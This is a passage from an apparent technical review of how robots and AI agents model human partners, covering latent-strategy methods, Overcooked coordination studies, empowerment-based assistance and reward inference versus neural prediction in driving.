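Compression also makes it harder to reuse what the robot has learned. If a robot estimates that somebody prefers tea to coffee, it can use that estimate for shopping as well as for breakfast. But the eight numbers that LILI learns at breakfast predict the robot's rewards there, and they might not include the preference at all if the robot's only job at breakfast was to open doors.

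### Partners who react differently

LILI's encoder uses the latest interaction and applies the same rule to everyone. Parekh and Losey (2022) argue in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* that this is why it fails with real people. One person may copy the robot's last choice while another deliberately avoids it, and the same person may switch between the two from day to day.

Their method, RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent), uses two summaries. The vector $z$ describes the partner's strategy in the current interaction, as before, and $p$ describes how this partner tends to change strategy. The robot estimates $p$ from the last $m$ strategies and uses it to predict the next one:

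$$p = \mathcal{E}_p(z^i, z^{i-1}, \ldots, z^{i-m+1}), \qquad z^{i+1} = \phi(p, z^i, \tau^i).$$

The policy also receives a measure of how uncertain these predictions are, so it can choose a safe action when the person's behaviour is hard to predict.

In the first of two experiments, 22 people played a form of tag, hiding somewhere on a circle while a virtual robot tried to reach them. The robot started with no experience and played 15,000 rounds with each method, an average of about 680 per person. It caught people 37% more often with RILI than with LILI. In early trials everyone had gone to the point opposite the robot, which a one-line rule could have predicted, so Parekh and Losey limited how far players could move between rounds to get more varied behaviour.

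The other experiment used a real robot arm and 11 people. In each round the person picked one of five coloured blocks, and the robot tried to pick the same one. Both methods had trained for 10,000 rounds with a simulated person who sometimes copied the robot's last choice, sometimes avoided it and sometimes worked through the blocks in order. They then played 30 rounds with each participant. LILI chose the middle block in 86.7% of rounds, while people chose it in only 33.6%. The middle block is a cautious choice because it is never very far from the right one. RILI matched people's choices significantly more often. Participants had been asked to settle on a pattern and stick to it, which presumably made them easier to predict than most people.

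The robot could not see the person's choice in either experiment, but its reward depended on how close it came to that choice, so something had to measure the distance and report it. A robot learning this way in a real kitchen would need a reliable score for every breakfast, which tired people are unlikely to provide.

Parekh and Losey also asked how well a trained robot would do with somebody new, and adapted a theorem about supervised learning to find out. Suppose that the robot has worked with $N$ kinds of partner drawn at random from some population, and that costs run from 0 to 1. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its expected cost with others from that population is at most

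$$\text{measured cost} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \log(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where KL measures how far the learned distribution over summaries has moved from its starting point. Even if KL were zero, 40 partners would leave a margin of 0.26 at $\delta = 0.05$, which is a quarter of the whole scale. With 400 partners the margin would be 0.09. The real cost stayed below the bound in simulation. But the guarantee is only for new partners from the same population, so a robot that practised with students has no guarantee with their grandparents.

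A robot can also encourage its partner to change strategy less often. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2022) gave the robot an extra reward for getting its partner to settle on a single strategy, since a stable partner is easier to learn to work with. This made learning more efficient in simulated driving, communication and robotic manipulation.

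### Sorting partners into types

LILI and RILI update their summaries between interactions, but people can also change their approach during a task. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, a system that can follow such changes. It plays a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare orders within a time limit.

The researchers began with recordings of artificial agents playing together. They trained a network to compress a player's recent behaviour into a vector and predict the player's next several actions from it. They then grouped the vectors into clusters, each representing a type of partner, and could generate practice partners of any type by running the network in reverse. They also trained a cooperator that adjusts its preferences among actions to the type of partner it is playing with. On a server with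 five graphics cards, the prediction network took four to six hours to train and the cooperator took about 24.

During a game, TALENTS keeps a weight $w_c$ for each of $K$ types. When the partner takes action $a$ after observation $o$, it updates every weight by

$$w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_c\, p(a \mid z_c, o)^{\eta}}{\sum_{c'} w_{c'}\, p(a \mid z_{c'}, o)^{\eta}} + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

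and then responds to the type with the highest weight. With $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, this is Bayes' rule. TALENTS therefore weighs the evidence in much the same way as a robot that infers goals. The difference is that its likelihoods come from recorded behaviour instead of a planner.

The $\alpha$ term lets the estimate of the partner's type change when the partner's behaviour does. Suppose there are two types, and each action is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely under the partner's real type as under the other. Without the term, Bayes' rule gives odds of nearly 500 million to one after ten actions. If the partner then switches type, it takes ten contrary actions to return to even odds. With $\alpha = 0.05$, no type's weight can fall below 0.025, and two contrary actions are enough to put the new type ahead. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version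 of TALENTS without this term failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each person played a four-minute round with TALENTS, another with a cooperator that had trained directly with the original population of agents, and a third with GAMMA, which had trained with generated partners but did not sort them into types. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly more than teams with either of the others, even though TALENTS had never trained on human data. People also rated it higher for trust and fluency than the cooperator trained directly with the population. The researchers slowed the agents down to human speed, so the comparison wasn't quite natural.

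With artificial partners, TALENTS was best in three of the four kitchen layouts. In the fourth, where the two cooks have strictly separate duties, the cooperator trained directly with the population did better. It scored about 79 points and TALENTS about 57 when all three methods used the most varied training population. The researchers suspect that practising with so many ineffective partners left TALENTS with too little reward to learn from. Knowing a partner's type may also help less when the layout already determines who does what.

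The researchers acknowledge that TALENTS can generalise only to people who behave somewhat like the agents in its training data. When a person uses a completely new strategy, it responds as it would to the nearest known type. This is a sensible fallback, but the person may still behave quite differently from that type.

The people in these studies mostly chose their own way of playing, so the results are better evidence than LILI's test against a single expert. They support the claim that different people need different summaries. But neither study included a robot that inferred its partner's goals or beliefs, so the results don't show whether a fuller model would have done even better.

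### Putting beliefs back in

Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced ToMnet in 2018, before LILI. This neural network compresses recordings of an agent's past behaviour into an embedding (a list of numbers) and uses it to predict what the agent will do next. ToMnet learns from recordings of many agents, without a hand-written planner, and can make predictions about agents it wasn't trained on.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that such embeddings may contain traces of what an agent believes and what it wants, but mix them together. Nobody can therefore change the belief, leave the desire alone and see how the prediction changes. Such a model may predict very well that a person will go to the left cupboard, but it can't be used to predict what they would do if someone told them about the swap.

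Their own system, SMToM, is still learned, but its network has separate parts. It predicts where simulated pedestrians are going. The pedestrians choose among 24 places and may wrongly believe that up to five of them are closed. One part of the network estimates a pedestrian's preferences from past trips. Another estimates which places the pedestrian thinks are open, partly by comparing recent trips with older ones. If the pedestrian suddenly stops visiting a favourite café, for example, that suggests they think it has closed. The part that predicts the destination receives only these estimates and the path so far.

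The table shows how often each method's first guess was right when pedestrians had patterns of false belief that were absent from the training data.

| Method | Half the path visible | Three-quarters visible |
|---|---|---|
| Most-visited place | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Network using the current path only | 25.8% | 40.4% |
| Path plus embeddings of past trips | 26.3% | 38.8% |
| Same, with belief and preference labels in training | 28.5% | 40.3% |
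| SMToM | 34.4% | 47.9% |
| Inverse planner that knows how pedestrians walk | 34.0% | 48.3% |

Adding the ordinary embeddings to the current path barely improved predictions. SMToM did considerably better, performing as well as an inverse planner that combined each pedestrian's past destinations with the Boltzmann formula. The planner had a large advantage in this simulation because everyone took nearly the shortest route, which real pedestrians do less consistently.

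SMToM's explicit beliefs seem to have contributed little to the improvement. When Doering and colleagues removed the belief part, accuracy on their standard tests changed by less than one percentage point. Removing the preference part lowered accuracy much more. SMToM was also poor at spotting false beliefs, scoring 33% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. In these tests, a summary of preferences was nearly enough for prediction alone.

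The belief part was useful for what-if questions. When the researchers edited it so that a pedestrian believed their destination was closed, the predicted probability of going there reliably fell. A robot needs this kind of prediction to decide whether to mention that the bowls have moved. But SMToM learned its beliefs and preferences from correct labels, which the researchers had only because they wrote the simulation, and which nobody has for real people.

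### A partner as a short program

A summary can consist of short computer programs instead of numbers. Jha and colleagues describe a partner this way in their system, ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables), on the theory that much everyday behaviour is routine.

ROTE gives a language model a record of what an agent observed and did, sometimes after converting it into a plain description. The language model writes many short Python programs that might have produced the behaviour. Each program, $\lambda$, can keep track of which stage of a routine it has reached, and for any observation it gives exactly one action. ROTE then weighs the programs with Bayes' rule:

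$$P(\lambda \mid h) \;\propto\; P(\lambda)\prod_t P(a_t \mid o_t, \lambda).$$

ROTE assigns probability $1 - \epsilon$ to the program's action at each step and divides the remaining $\epsilon$ equally among the other actions. It can also replace unlikely programs with new ones, which helped early on when it had few programs. To make a prediction, it runs the most probable programs and combines their answers according to their weights.

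With six possible actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, a match has probability 0.9 and any particular mismatch 0.02. If two programs start out equally probable, and one fits all five of an agent's actions while the other fits four, the first ends up with a probability of 98%. Small and large departures from the routine count the same, because a program contains no measure of how much an error matters. The Boltzmann formula distinguishes between them, so it is better suited to people who depart from the routine only when doing so makes little difference.

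Jha and colleagues first tested ROTE on artificial agents in a grid world with coloured blocks. Each agent followed one of ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling or looking for all the green blocks. ROTE predicted their actions better than a network trained to imitate them, a language model that answered directly, and AutoToM. Both ROTE and AutoToM used small language models of 8 to 16 billion parameters, whereas AutoToM's own evaluation had used GPT-4o.

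In the human study, ten people acted out their own interpretation of each script without seeing the code. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five actions. ROTE predicted about as accurately as these observers, and again more accurately than the other methods. It beat the observers on repetitive patterns such as moving in an L-shape, but they were much better at anticipating someone who was patrolling the grid clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

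The human players were given scripts to follow. The experiment shows that ROTE can recover a script despite the variation people introduce when they perform it, but it is much weaker evidence that people follow scripts without being given one.

After watching a scripted agent for 20 steps in one grid, ROTE also predicted the agent's next ten actions in a different grid, using the same programs and weights. Its accuracy fell, but it still beat every other method. A rule such as "patrol anticlockwise" applies in any grid, whereas a network trained to imitate may have learned details specific to the original grid.

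For a single prediction, ROTE is slower than the imitating network or a direct answer from a language model, because it has to write and weigh the programs first. After that, it can rerun them with very little computation, while the other language-model methods have to generate new text for every step. Its prediction time therefore grows orders of magnitude more slowly as it predicts further ahead. This advantage lasts as long as the person keeps to the routine. The comparison left out efficient hand-built planners such as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm, which don't need to generate text.

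Jha and colleagues also varied how strictly the programs had to follow a fixed set of stages. The strictest version did as well as the others for the scripted agents, but a looser version that still named the stages was best for the human players. In a household simulator, where artificial agents tidied toys and washed plates without seeing everything, the strict version did significantly worse than open-ended code. The researchers suggest inverse planning may suit such settings better. Open-ended ROTE still beat the other methods there, but it only had to predict which of 19 high-level tools an agent would use next.

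ROTE predicts an agent's actions without inferring what the agent wants or believes. Jha and colleagues suggest that predicting actions may differ less from modelling beliefs than it seems to, because some philosophers regard a belief as only a disposition to act. They add that nobody has yet tested whether the structure of ROTE's programs matches how people think about one another.

Some of the programs do have goals written into them. In the kitchen, ROTE might write one program in which the person walks to the left cupboard every morning and another in which they walk to wherever the mugs are. Both predict the person equally well until somebody moves the mugs to the cupboard on the right. If the person still goes left the next morning, ROTE will shift almost all its weight to the first program and predict that they will go left again the day after. But the person may not have known about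 the move, and now that they have found bowls in the left cupboard, they will probably go right.

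## Doing without a model of the partner's reward

ROTE leaves out beliefs and rewards but still predicts what the person will do. Prediction is only a means of acting well together, so a designer could instead train a robot directly for good joint behaviour. Let $S(\pi_C, \pi_p)$ be the score that a cooperator with policy $\pi_C$ earns with a partner whose policy is $\pi_p$. The designer collects a set of practice partners, $\mathcal{P}$, and searches for the policy that maximises

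$$J(\pi_C) = E_{\pi_p \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[S(\pi_C, \pi_p)\big].$$

The formula has no term for what the partner wants or believes. If responding to some fact about a partner raises the score, training will tend to produce a policy that responds to it, even if the designer never thought of it. The designer also doesn't have to assume how rational people are. But the method needs both a way to score the pair's work and practice partners who resemble real people in the ways that matter.

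### Two cooks

Most of the evidence comes from a simplified version of *Overcooked* that Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it, which earns both of them 20 points. The five standard kitchens include a ring-shaped one where cooks going in opposite directions block each other, and one where neither cook can finish a soup alone.

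An agent can learn to cook through self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. This method produced very strong Go players, but Carroll and colleagues argue that it worked because Go is competitive. An opponent's unexpected mistake can only help the agent, whereas a partner's mistake can ruin a plan that relied on the partner.

Carroll and colleagues compared an agent trained by self-play with one trained in a small population of similar agents and one trained with a cloned human, a network that had learned from recorded games which action people tend to take in each situation. Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than the other two in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but the researchers had excluded 41 games,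 many of them because the person seemed to be testing the agent or getting in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance.

The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and would wait for the person to collect soup from it while the person was filling the other pot.

### Practising with many partners

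A cloned human is a black-box model of a person, although the robot uses it only for practice. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent without a cloned human. Their method, fictitious co-play (FCP), first trains 32 self-play agents separately so that they learn different ways of playing. It saves a copy of each agent before, halfway through and after training, which gives 96 partners of varying skill. A new agent then learns to play well with all of them.

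In a study with 114 people, teams with the FCP agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with any of the other agents, including one trained with a cloned human. People also preferred FCP as a partner, though their preference for it over the clone-trained agent was only just significant. Without the unskilled partners, meaning the untrained and half-trained versions, deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

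The clone in that study learned from half of just five recorded games per kitchen, so it was a weak test of human data. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) made a fuller comparison in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. Their method, GAMMA, learns from recorded games by people, artificial agents or both to generate new practice partners. TALENTS, which later outscored GAMMA with people, also does this. Eighty people played in two difficult kitchens, one of which allowed both onion and tomato soup. The table shows average team scores. MEP is a population trained to behave more diversely than FCP's.

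| Practice partners | Onion kitchen | Two-soup kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Generated from FCP population | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generated from MEP population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Cloned humans | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generated from human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generated from MEP and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Here the cloned humans were much better practice partners than the FCP population, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues found. One participant said of the FCP agent, "He got in the way and didn't help at all." Generated partners usually helped, but not always by a significant margin. In the two-soup kitchen, the best method's lead over cloned humans could easily be chance, so practising with partners cloned from a few dozen recorded games worked about as well there as practising with the most elaborate artificial population.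 A generative model also can't produce behaviour that is missing from its data. Another population never learned to make tomato soup, and neither did the agent that practised with partners generated from it.

All these agents are trained with a reward function that is known and fixed in advance, a requirement Strouse and colleagues acknowledge for their method. Such agents can fail when the person has preferences of their own. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes, but the FCP agent adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. The paper proposes adding practice partners with many different preferences. The agent then does not have to infer anyone's reward during the game, but a designer has to decide which preferences to include, much as the designer of an inverse planner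 has to list the possible goals.

### Practising in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent had to handle many different kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They trained their agent, CEC, only by self-play, in kitchens drawn from about $10^{17}$ possible layouts.

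A simpler game shows why this might help. Two players score by moving to different green squares. On a fixed grid, two copies of an agent can settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner who has learned the opposite. When the squares and starting positions keep changing, such a rule helps little. With unfamiliar partners on a grid it had not trained on, CEC scored 0.931, close to the 0.955 a perfect response would score.

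Eighty people then played *Overcooked* in two kitchens that were new to CEC but that FCP and E3T had trained in. CEC scored significantly more than FCP but less than E3T, which includes a network that predicts the partner's actions. People still rated CEC as the better partner, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that moving out of people's way and adapting to their weaker strategies may have lowered its score. With artificial partners in 100 new kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero, because their training had prepared them for new partners but not for new layouts.

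In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, CECP, across many kitchens with a varied population of partners that had also trained across many kitchens. CECP also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. When 73 people played with six agents, CECP scored significantly more than the other five, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered its scores with unfamiliar artificial partners. Predicting the partner therefore seems useful even in a method that never estimates a reward function.

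It is unclear whether CECP is now the best method with people, because the study didn't include E3T or GAMMA. None of these human studies included an assistant that infers goals or beliefs by inverse planning. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) supports the general approach, because an agent that had practised with varied, imperfect partners also coordinated well with 40 people. But many comparisons still rely on artificial partners, and *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) treats it as an open question whether rankings from such tests hold with people.

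These methods need less interaction with people because the agents practise extensively in simulation. Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps, which would take more than six years of continuous play at their human participants' speed of 300 steps a minute. A designer without a good simulator of the kitchen cannot train a robot this way.

### Keeping the person's options open

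An assistant can also try to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions affect the future. This approach needs no score for the task. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Salge and Polani proposed in 2017 to protect human empowerment as part of a substitute for Asimov's laws of robotics.

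Myers and colleagues developed a version for complex environments in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Let $a^H$ be the person's action in state $s$, and let $s^+$ be a state some random number of steps later. The action's influence is the mutual information

$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = E\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}\right].$$

This quantity is zero if the future is the same whatever the person does, and it grows as different actions lead to more clearly different futures. "Effective empowerment" adds it up over time, giving later steps less weight. It measures the influence of the person's actual behaviour, whereas the original definition of empowerment measures the most influence any behaviour could achieve.

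Suppose a trolley blocks the right-hand side of the kitchen, so the person ends up at the left cupboard whichever way they set off. For this choice alone, their empowerment is 0 bits, because their first step doesn't affect where they end up. If the robot moves the trolley and the person is equally likely to go either way, their empowerment rises to 1 bit. This helps the person if they wanted a bowl and does no harm if they wanted a mug, so the robot doesn't need to work out which they wanted.

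If both sides are clear and the person steps left, a robot that infers goals at $\beta = 1$ would fetch a mug and save them 2.8 seconds on average. But fetching whichever item matches the person's first step leaves their empowerment at 1 bit, so this measure gives no reason to do it. If empowerment were measured over a longer period, saving time might increase it, because the person would reach their next choice sooner.

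Keeping options open can also be harmful. Someone who prefers fruit salad but keeps giving in to biscuits might lock the tin away to remove the option, and a robot that maximises empowerment has a reason to unlock it. Myers and colleagues give the more serious example of a couple who decide to have a child although it will limit where they can go on holiday.

They also prove that empowerment can stand in for reward under certain conditions. If $\mathcal{E}$ is effective empowerment and $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, then for a long enough horizon

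$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}.$$

High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann formula, that every state is reachable and that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. Real people care about far fewer outcomes, and a good average does not help the person who wanted the tin locked.

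In a cramped *Overcooked* kitchen, the empowering assistant scored 91.3 when partnered with a model trained to imitate human play, compared with 39.2 for an assistant that inferred the reward. But an assistant that moved at random scored 69.3, so the reward-inferring assistant was a weak example of that approach. The empowering assistant also did best in two other kitchens, by smaller margins. Myers and colleagues did not test the empowering assistant with real people.

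*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. The assistant learns to write text to which a language model assigns high probability, such as boilerplate, and to stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. It depends on a prediction of what the programmer would write, but it does not infer their goal.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that empowering one person can disempower another. In the kitchen, the robot might move the trolley out of one person's way and into someone else's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes combining the power of everyone affected, and measures each person's power by their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. This measure doesn't require guessing their actual goals, so the robot can't use it to decide whether to bring a mug or a bowl.

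### Is there a partner model inside the policy?

A policy trained with varied partners may contain a partner model that nobody designed. That model could be wrong, and its errors would be harder to find than those in a written list of goals. Finding such a model wouldn't show that designers should have built one by hand.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, looked for a model of the partner in agents with memory that were trained only to produce soup quickly. The partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and served soup, and the agent could choose which of these jobs its partner did. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of a game the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data, but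 they improved as the agent saw more of its partner. They did much worse on agents trained without being able to choose the partner's job. The agents also tended to give new partners the job those partners did faster, which suggests that the agents used the information.

Stronger evidence would come from changing the memory and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did this with an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle. The researchers used their probes' findings to edit the agent's internal representations so that it would follow a different route. This worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, compared with about 30% for edits based on random probes. The equivalent test for a cooking agent would be to overwrite its memory of its partner as "slow at serving" with "fast at serving" and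 see whether it gives the partner that job.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), language models including GPT-6 Astra write whole policies for cooperative games as programs, so anyone can check how a policy responds to a partner by reading its code, without needing a probe.

An agent that knows a partner's speed may still know little about what the partner wants or believes. In the standard version of *Overcooked*, both cooks see the whole kitchen and earn the same points, so an agent gains little from representing private goals or false beliefs. A better test of whether an agent represents beliefs would be the kitchen where someone has moved the bowls to the left cupboard, where the mugs used to be. Suppose a robot has trained with people who sometimes miss the swap, and it now brings a mug to someone who missed it and steps left. If the robot's memory contains a record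 of what the person saw, changing that record to "saw the swap" should make the robot bring a bowl, even though the person took the same step.

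## Does assuming a mind save data?

Agents can practise with simulated partners for a billion steps. A robot that learns from real people gets far less practice, and its early mistakes may annoy or injure someone. Assuming that the person pursues goals ought to reduce the data the robot needs. The robot then has to learn only what the person cares about and can predict their reactions with a planner, whereas a black-box network has to learn the reactions directly.

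Swamy and colleagues tested this in a driving simulation, and their paper has two versions. In the original, which lists Choudhury as first author, a robot car starts behind another car and has to get past it. In the revised version, the robot car has to merge ahead of the other car. In both, a computer program plays the human driver, and the robot car has to anticipate how that driver will react to its moves.

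### Getting a driver to make room

Reward inference, which the paper calls theory of mind, assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of features. In the original version these were distance from other cars, distance from the lane edges, forward progress, gentle control and staying on the road. Once it has estimated the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, the method computes the driver's best response to any plan $u_R$ that the robot might follow, and the robot picks the plan that works out best for itself:

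$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_H, u_R), \qquad u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big).$$

The formula assumes that the driver knows the robot's plan in advance. This is unrealistic, but it avoids an endless regress in which the driver and the robot each try to predict the other's predictions. The assumed mind is simple, with preferences but no false beliefs.

The black-box method uses the same planner but replaces $u_H^*$ with a neural network that predicts the driver's next moves from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. Any difference between the two methods therefore comes from how they predict the driver.

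The model-free method, PPO, learns by trial and error without predicting the driver. It was at a disadvantage because the other two methods already had the equations for how cars move. To compensate, the researchers in the original study let PPO practise on an empty road first, but this hardly helped.

The source of the data mattered as much as the amount. Off-policy data come from situations that the robot's policy didn't create, such as recordings of the driver reacting to a car on a preset route. To collect on-policy data, the robot drives with its latest model, records how the driver reacts, retrains and repeats the process. The revised version adds idealised data, which show how the driver reacts to a robot that already follows the best policy. Nobody could collect these in practice, because a robot with the best policy would have nothing left to learn, but they show whether the network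 could learn the task from the right examples.

In the merging task, reward inference did well with little data. The network needed about ten times as much data, and learned to merge only when that data was idealised. PPO used several orders of magnitude more and still did not do as well.

The network got stuck because the robot never tried to merge, so the training data contained no examples of the driver yielding. Suppose a successful merge is worth 10 to the robot, a collision is worth −100 and staying behind is worth 0. The robot should merge only if the estimated probability that the driver will yield is above 100/110, or about 0.91. If the network has been trained on no merges and its estimate is 0.5, the robot stays behind. It then records more driving without a merge, and retraining on that leaves the estimate unchanged. The network may predict all the recorded driving perfectly and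 still be wrong about how the driver would respond to a merge. Reward inference can avoid this problem because recordings of the driver braking behind slow traffic show that the driver dislikes collisions, and a planner can use this to predict that the driver would probably brake for a merging car too.

In the original task, the network never learned to get past the other car from off-policy recordings. It did learn from on-policy data, collected by practising with the driver, but it needed about a hundred times as much data as reward inference and still drove less smoothly. Reward inference needed less data in both versions, but the size of the saving differed, and on-policy data were enough for the network only in the original. Both results come from an ideal case, in which the simulated driver chose actions just as reward inference assumed.

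### Drivers who break the assumptions

The researchers then changed the driver without giving the robot any information about the change. The table lists the seven changes in the original version and compares reward inference with a network trained on on-policy data.

| The simulated driver... | Result |
|---|---|
| cannot see cars in blind spots | Reward inference stays ahead |
| dislikes having cars in blind spots | Reward inference stays ahead |
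| leaves the lane if the robot turns slightly towards it | Reward inference stays ahead |
| can turn and accelerate only half as sharply | Reward inference stays ahead |
| minds cars alongside more than cars behind | Network ahead after about 900 samples |
| plans one step ahead instead of five | Network ahead after about 500 samples |
| drives slowly and stops if a car comes close behind | Network far ahead |

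The first three results are less impressive than they look because those changes hardly affected this task. For example, a robot coming from behind spends almost no time in the driver's blind spot, and the two cars started in the same lane.

With the driver who planned only one step ahead, reward inference settled on a policy after about 250 samples and then stopped improving. The robot moved into another lane to get past. By 2,500 samples, the network had discovered that the robot could stay put and force the other car out of the way. More data cannot correct a false assumption that is built into the model, whereas the network had no such assumption to hold it back. (The robot's reward in this task was purely selfish, so a higher score did not mean more considerate driving.)

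When the researchers trained both methods with the original driver and tested them with the altered ones, reward inference did better every time, even with the panicking driver, for whom a retrained network would have far outperformed it. A robot that meets unfamiliar people and cannot retrain for each one may therefore be better off with a somewhat wrong theory of mind.

The revised version tested drivers with blind spots, short planning horizons, a tendency to panic and an aggressive style. Reward inference often kept its lead because errors in the inferred model happened to offset the robot's own short-sighted planning, not because it predicted these drivers better. For example, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead includes the difficulty of squeezing into a gap but misses most of the benefit of being in front. If the model also overestimates how readily the driver will yield, the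 planner underestimates that difficulty, and the two errors partly cancel. A robot with a better planner would lose this advantage, so these results are weak evidence of whether reward inference tolerates wrong assumptions in general.

Swamy and colleagues also tried an earlier task in which nearly any prediction gave the right plan. A designer facing such a task has no reason to build a better model of the driver. Even where the methods did differ, the evidence comes from simulated drivers in one kind of traffic. The researchers also chose the features by hand, and these may leave out things that real drivers care about.

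### Recordings of real drivers

*On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) compared a neural network with reward inference on recordings of real traffic. Each method predicted a car's position over the next 30 time steps. Both received the driver's path, such as which exit the driver would take from a roundabout, so neither had to infer a destination.

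The researchers trained both methods in one setting, then tested them in that setting and in a changed one. The table gives the average distance, in metres, between the predicted and actual positions. The last column gives the results for a hybrid that switches between the two methods.

| Test | Network | Reward inference | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar roundabout exit | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
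| New exits | 2.96 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Familiar map | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| New maps | 1.69 | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Clean observations | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Noisy observations | 7.09 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

The network was clearly better in familiar conditions and much worse in unfamiliar ones. On new exits, it sometimes predicted that cars would swerve towards the exit it was trained on, or drive through obstacles. Reward inference stayed fairly accurate throughout because its planner keeps cars on the road and away from each other wherever they are. Its mistakes were different, such as following the path it was given when that path was wrong.

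The amount of data seems to have mattered too. Both methods learned from 1,948 examples for the exit test and 39,764 for the map test. The network had a lower error in familiar conditions with the larger set, but reward inference did not. The test cases also differed, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the pattern from the simulations.

Reward inference does not always work this well with real people. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) rebuilt a driver model by Sadigh and colleagues, whose work was also the basis for that of Swamy and colleagues. They fitted the model separately to each of 5,581 lane changes on German motorways. The fitting failed for 2,302 of these, apparently because the procedure moved towards rewarding drivers for departing from their preferred speed.

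The researchers tested the other 3,279 models in the scenes they had learned from and gave them the exact future paths of the surrounding cars. The human drivers had all changed lanes safely in these scenes, but the models did so in only 40.2% of cases. They hit a car in 26.7%, left the road in 15.0% and stayed in lane in 18.1%.

This model had only four features and planned a fifth of a second ahead, or about six metres at the average speed in the recordings, which may explain some of the crashes. Sun and colleagues built more into their model, including a rule for following traffic and the driver's short-term goal. The contrast suggests that saving data by assuming a mind takes more design effort. Siebinga and colleagues didn't test a neural network, so their results don't show that one would have done better.

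The same trade-off appears outside driving. In the work on choices between gambles that Ho and Griffiths reviewed, networks came to outperform psychological theories as the data grew. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) reports that economic models of such choices carried over to new domains more reliably than two popular black-box algorithms. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a case with abundant data, in which Kuperwajs and colleagues trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of a four-in-a-row game. The networks revealed systematic errors in a model that assumed players search ahead using rules of thumb. Few robots will ever have that much data about the people they serve. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) also describes imitation as effective when data are abundant and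 test conditions resemble those in training.

Assumptions that have nothing to do with minds can also save data. ROTE, which assumes that people follow short programs, needed only 20 steps from each human player to outperform an imitation network that Jha and colleagues had trained on about 900 recordings of scripted agents. But ROTE also relied on a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text and code, so it had limited data only about the particular player.

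### Accurate predictions and useful ones

These comparisons on real data measure how well a model predicts or reproduces human driving, but a robot needs a model that helps it act well. According to *AToM* (2025), few studies compare how different predictors affect a robot's planning.

Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, examined the related question of whether the most lifelike model of a person makes the best practice partner for a robot. They built eight models of motorway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object. They fitted six of the driver models to the collection of German recordings that Siebinga and colleagues used. They trained a robot policy with each model, then tested every policy with models fitted to separate recordings.

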